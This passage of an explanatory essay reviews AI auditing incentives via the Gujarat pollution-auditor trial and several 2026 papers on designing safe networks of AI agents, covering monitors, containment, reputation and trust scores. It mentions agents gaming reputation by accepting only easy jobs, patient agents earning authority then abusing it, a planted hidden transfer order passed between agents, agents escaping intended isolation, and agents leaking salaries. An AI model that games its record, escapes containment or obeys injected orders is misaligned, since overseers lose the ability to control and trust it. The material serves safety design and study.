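A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when this interest changes. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the rest under the existing ones.

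The new rules changed the auditors' position in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the result.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, whereas the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were more truthful under the new ones, so Duflo and colleagues could attribute much of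 the improvement to incentives rather than to better auditors.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction is modest, but it shows that more honest reports affected how the plants behaved as well as what the regulator knew. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each change contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much weaker result.

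Under the Accord, AI companies will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules. The companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditors and have a second team repeat some of their work. A company could then no longer replace an auditor who had criticised it. The body would also need protection from political pressure, because a government that controlled it could use audits to punish a company it disliked, as the French crown used its control of the Champagne fairs against Flemish merchants.

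Randomly assigning auditors would achieve less with six companies than with hundreds of plants. Few organisations have the skills to audit advanced AI, and METR has already worked with several of the companies. An auditor could expect to audit the same company again and might want to stay on good terms with it.

Rechecking would also be harder than it is for a chimney, where two competent engineers should get similar measurements, because two honest teams could disagree about whether a model is likely to attack another company. Rechecks would work better for narrower facts, such as whether monitoring was switched on, whether staff responded to an alert or whether the transcripts were complete. Tracing 100 random messages to their authors tested the completeness of the transcripts and gave a clear answer.

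Gujarat's plants had reason to respond to the new audits because the reports went to a regulator that could penalise or close the plants. Under the Accord, an AI company's auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

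## Proposed designs for networks of AI agents

Three proposals from 2026 describe how to design a network of AI agents so that fewer failures can happen or the failures do less damage, whereas auditors usually examine systems that companies have already built. None of the papers reports a test on a network of working agents, so the support for each design is still mostly argument.

### Making unsafe states unreachable

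*Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers have to build trust into a network from the start ("bake it in"). It describes most current protections, such as filters that inspect an agent's messages or a second model that reviews its work, as "bolted on".

Their model treats the network as a machine that moves from one state to the next. A state is a complete description of the network at one moment. S is the set of all possible states, and S_safe is the set of those that satisfy the safety rules. When the network is in state s and an agent takes an action a, such as sending a message or using a tool, the transition rule δ gives the next state, δ(s, a). (This δ is unrelated to the one in the merchants' formula.)

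In a bolted-on design, δ can lead anywhere in S. A monitor inspects each result, and the network moves to δ(s, a) if the monitor judges it safe or stays at s if not. If the monitor misses something, the network enters an unsafe state. In a baked-in design, δ itself has to meet a condition:

δ(s, a) is in S_safe for every s in S_safe and every action a.

A network that starts in a safe state remains in a safe state at every later step. No agent can change this, however clever or malicious.

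Yao and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an agent to find a person by their US Social Security number. In a bolted-on system, the agent can read the numbers, and a filter is meant to keep them out of its answer. In a baked-in system, the agent has no access to the field that contains the numbers, so it can't leak them.

The two designs are more alike than the slogan implies. The bolted-on design would also meet the baked-in condition if the monitor never made a mistake and checked every action before it took effect, because every step would then lead to a safe state or leave the network unchanged. What matters is whether a computer can check the safety rule exactly and whether agents can get around the check. Agents may get around it even if the designers intend to contain them, since OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

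### Why safe agents can make an unsafe network

Yao and colleagues describe four ways agents can cause harm together even when each one passes its own checks. They propose four properties, or "pillars", in response.

| What goes wrong | Example | Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's output misleads another | A web-reading agent gives a finance agent a summary that contains a hidden order to transfer money | Compositional robustness: nothing an untrusted agent produces can lead to an unsafe state |
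| Agents understand a request differently | One agent asks for the best route, meaning a safe one, and another picks the shortest, through a conflict zone | Semantic containment: the action has to fit what the sender meant |
| Harmless pieces combine | One agent supplies anonymous medical records and another supplies voter lists, which together identify patients | Accountability: every state carries a record of the agents that contributed to it |
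| Agents never finish | A coding agent keeps resubmitting a faulty program to a testing agent | Cross-boundary reliability: work stops within a fixed budget |

Accountability is different from the other pillars because it would show who had exposed the patients but wouldn't keep their records private.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even if neither could reach it alone. For instance, one of Maya's agents might be able to read her medical records but not contact anyone outside, while another can send emails but not read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can do it together if the first can pass notes to the second.

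Testing each agent separately would therefore miss the problem, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. A designer can more easily restrict which agents may pass information to which others.

### Where exact rules run out

The baked-in approach works best when a programmer can write the rule exactly. Ordinary code can hide a field, enforce a $70 spending limit or stop a task after 100 steps. But a purchase can satisfy an exact rule and still be wrong. Maya's folding bicycle, for example, met her signed conditions but didn't fit under her desk.

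Semantic containment is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. In Yao and colleagues' formula, a function C equals 1 if an action is consistent with the request, and every consistent action must lead to a result the sender wanted. But something has to calculate C, and if a language model does, the network depends on judgments that can be wrong, which is the weakness of a bolted-on design.

Yao and colleagues suggest replacing free text with forms that have fixed fields, so that an agent asking for a route would have to specify "safest" or "shortest". This would prevent the misunderstanding in their example, but only if the form's designer had anticipated it. They acknowledge that agents' possible actions are hard to list because agents work in ordinary language. Strict rules would make agents less useful, while loose ones would allow unsafe states again. None of the 35 existing techniques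 they rated fully achieved semantic containment.

There is also a mathematical limit on verifying that agents are safe, which Franco and Gershenson (2026) derive from the halting problem in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. An agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program will finish, and no method can do that for every program.

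They also prove that no automatic filter can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one and let all other programs through. Limiting the agent to a list of approved tools doesn't solve this if one of them runs code, because the agent can give that tool the dangerous program as data. Real computers have limited time and memory, so a filter could in principle check whether a program behaves like the dangerous one, but the check can take impractically long.

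Built-in safety is still possible despite these results. A filter can stop every dangerous program if its designer accepts that it will also block many harmless ones. A designer can also give agents only tools that are simple enough to check. An agent that can look up prices and spend up to $70 is much easier to check than one that can write and run its own software. But many people want agents for their ability to write and run software.

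Yao and colleagues describe their work as a vision paper and haven't built the network. Their table lists expected rather than measured results, in which monitoring more than doubles the time a task takes and built-in rules add almost no time.

### Public reputation and private thresholds

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind consider how an agent should decide whom to give a task to. They define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for a particular task.

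Maya's agent might accept a delivery agent that has completed 95 per cent of its jobs on time, while a hospital sending blood samples might require 99.9 per cent. Both can use the same record and reach different decisions, so the network doesn't need a single score for everyone to follow. Yao and colleagues also reject a single score, because an agent that is good at analysing data may be unfit to run a company's servers.

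Under the proposal, an agent's authority would grow as it builds a good record. A new agent might have a low limit on the value of each transaction and need a person's approval, while one with a strong reputation could work with little supervision. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would cancel its permissions at once, including any it had passed on to other agents.

In the merchants' formula, the low limit keeps G, the gain from cheating, small until the agent has a reputation worth protecting. But a patient attacker can earn authority and then abuse it, as happened in the xz attack.

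### Records built on easy tasks

An agent can also gain authority by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this trick can work even if nobody can alter the agent's record. The invented figures below show how misleading the total can be.

| | Easy jobs completed | Hard jobs completed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 970 of 980 | 10 of 20 | 98% |
| Agent B | 198 of 200 | 640 of 800 | 84% |

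Agent A has the better overall record, but Agent B succeeds at 80 per cent of hard jobs and Agent A at only half. A client with a hard job who looked only at overall records would choose the wrong agent. Judging agents by their overall records would also discourage good agents from taking hard jobs.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the total with signed credentials, each for a particular skill. A client that needed a legal translation would look for an agent with a credential in that skill from a reputable issuer. This would solve the problem in the table, but clients would have to trust the issuers, and someone would have to decide which jobs counted as hard. Clients can also lie, for instance by reporting failures that never happened to damage a competitor's agent.

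### Passing work along a chain

An agent that accepts a job may give part of it to another agent, which may do the same. Suppose Maya's agent hires a delivery agent, which hires a courier's agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the permissions the next one needs. The courier's agent might be able to read Maya's address but not change it or see her payment details. An attacker who hijacked the last agent in the chain would then gain very little access.

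Responsibility would pass along the chain of contracts. If the courier lost the bicycle, Maya's agent would claim compensation from the delivery agent, which would claim it from the courier's agent. Maya's agent couldn't watch the courier directly, so the delivery agent would sign a report on the courier's work and be responsible for its accuracy. In a long chain, agents at certain points would have to either accept liability for everything that happened further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the start for new permission.

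The proposal would also have agents agree on how to check a job before it starts. If nobody can check the result, the client would split the job into smaller parts until each part can be tested. Testing is practical for software, where an agent can run the program, but much harder for a request such as "design an appealing logo". For disputed work, both sides would put up money, and a panel of people or AI agents would decide which side loses its money.

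All this checking takes time and money. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury and that agents might skip checks to offer lower prices, so they want minimum standards that apply to everyone.

The paper describes a framework and reports no experiments, but it identifies gaps in existing software. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, lets an agent mark a task as complete without attaching proof, and the payment protocol AP2 has no built-in way to hold money until someone has checked the work. Tomašev and colleagues sketch data fields that could fill these gaps.

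### When agents trust one another too much

The third proposal responds to an experiment by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. In each of 19 scenarios, one agent held sensitive information and another asked it for help. In one, a project manager's agent needed only a team's total pay to plan a budget, so an answer that also gave names and individual salaries revealed too much.

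Xu and colleagues set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and collected 1,488 exchanges. The table shows how often the agent revealed too much in their main set of tests.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

They call this a paradox because they found that trust also made agents more successful at their tasks. The evidence for that is weaker, because the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B, 5 per cent at low trust and 71 per cent at high trust, are the same as its exposure rates. Some increase in exposure is unsurprising, since the trust setting directly loosened the agent's checks and made its answers more detailed. But the size of the increase varied a lot between models, so a setting that is fairly safe for one could be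 unsafe for another.

Two defences reduced Llama-3-8B's exposure rate at the highest trust setting. Dividing the sensitive information among several agents cut it from 71 to 38 per cent, and adding a guardian agent as a supervisor cut it to 36 per cent. But at the lowest setting, dividing the information raised the rate from 5 to 15 per cent, partly because the agents had to exchange more messages.

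### A score that follows the weakest layer

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, argue that one kind of good conduct should not be enough to earn an agent more power. An agent might be friendly and cooperative while confidently making false claims. Their system scores five "layers" of trust: the accuracy of an agent's claims, its behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, its accountability to others and its compliance with institutional rules. It works as follows:

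1. After each interaction, the system checks every layer and updates its score. In the paper's simulation, a failed check counts three times as much as a passed one. An agent that passes 90 per cent of its checks therefore settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75.
2. A low score in a basic layer reduces the scores of the layers that depend on it. If an agent's claims are often false, its good behaviour counts for less.
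3. The system combines the five results into one score.
4. It lets the agent do something risky, such as make a payment, only if the combined score and any especially relevant layers are high enough. It repeats this test at every step, so the agent loses the permission if its scores fall.

The combined score is a power mean. With n layers of equal weight, it is

((T₁ᵖ + T₂ᵖ + … + Tₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

where each T is a layer's score and p sets how much the weakest layer matters. The plain mean has p = 1, and the harmonic mean has p = −1. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose an agent has only three layers, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 after step 2, and needs 0.55 to make a payment.

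| Rule | Combined score | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.70 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | 0.54 | No |
| Power mean with p = −6, as in the simulation | 0.36 | No |
| Weakest link | 0.30 | No |

Under the plain mean, two good scores hide a serious weakness. The weakest-link rule prevents this, but one faulty check could shut out an honest agent. A value such as −6 lets strong layers offset a weak one only slightly. With five equally weighted layers, the combined score is at most about 31 per cent above the lowest layer's score.

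Nipu and colleagues prove that once a basic layer has failed badly enough, an agent can't keep a high-risk permission through good behaviour alone. The proof assumes that each layer has an informative check, which is a strong assumption for accuracy because someone or something has to know when the agent is wrong. A patient attacker could also pass every check until it attacks.

The only test was a numerical simulation of one agent, with no language model. The simulation drew the results of the checks at random. After 80 steps, the accuracy of the agent's claims fell from about 90 per cent to 30 per cent, while its behaviour stayed good. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew the high-risk permission after an average of 3.1 steps.

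That speed may mean that honest agents lose their permission after a few ordinary mistakes. By the paper's formulas, three steps would lower the accuracy score only from about 0.75 to 0.68, so the combined score must already have been close to the 0.55 limit. The paper doesn't report how often honest agents lost their permission this way.

### How reliability combines across agents

A chain of agents, like a chain of recommendations, becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If Maya's purchase takes ten steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole purchase succeeds about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). With a hundred such steps, it would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. For a ten-step purchase to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

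*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study by Barrak in which agents planned, carried out and reviewed a task. Later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors, and a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure.

The figure of 90 per cent assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model often fail together. This can make a chain more reliable. If all ten steps failed on the same 1 per cent of purchases, the chain would succeed 99 per cent of the time. Shared failures do harm when copies check one another, because they tend to miss the same errors. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the work is correct, as is agreement between open-source projects that copy one another's Vouch lists.

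*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this effect with forecasting questions. The correlation between the errors of agents running the same model was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth:

N/(1 + (N−1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Ten agents are therefore worth about 1.4. As a group, they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 per cent. Some of the correlation may come from the questions, since most forecasters miss the same surprising events.

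Using different models helps, but only to a limited extent. The correlation between different models in the same study was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote produced less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

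A weaker check of a different kind can be more useful than another strong model. If a model misses one error in ten, adding nine copies that miss the same errors will still leave one in ten undetected. Adding an ordinary program that catches only half of all errors, but whose misses are independent of the model's, would reduce that to one in 20.
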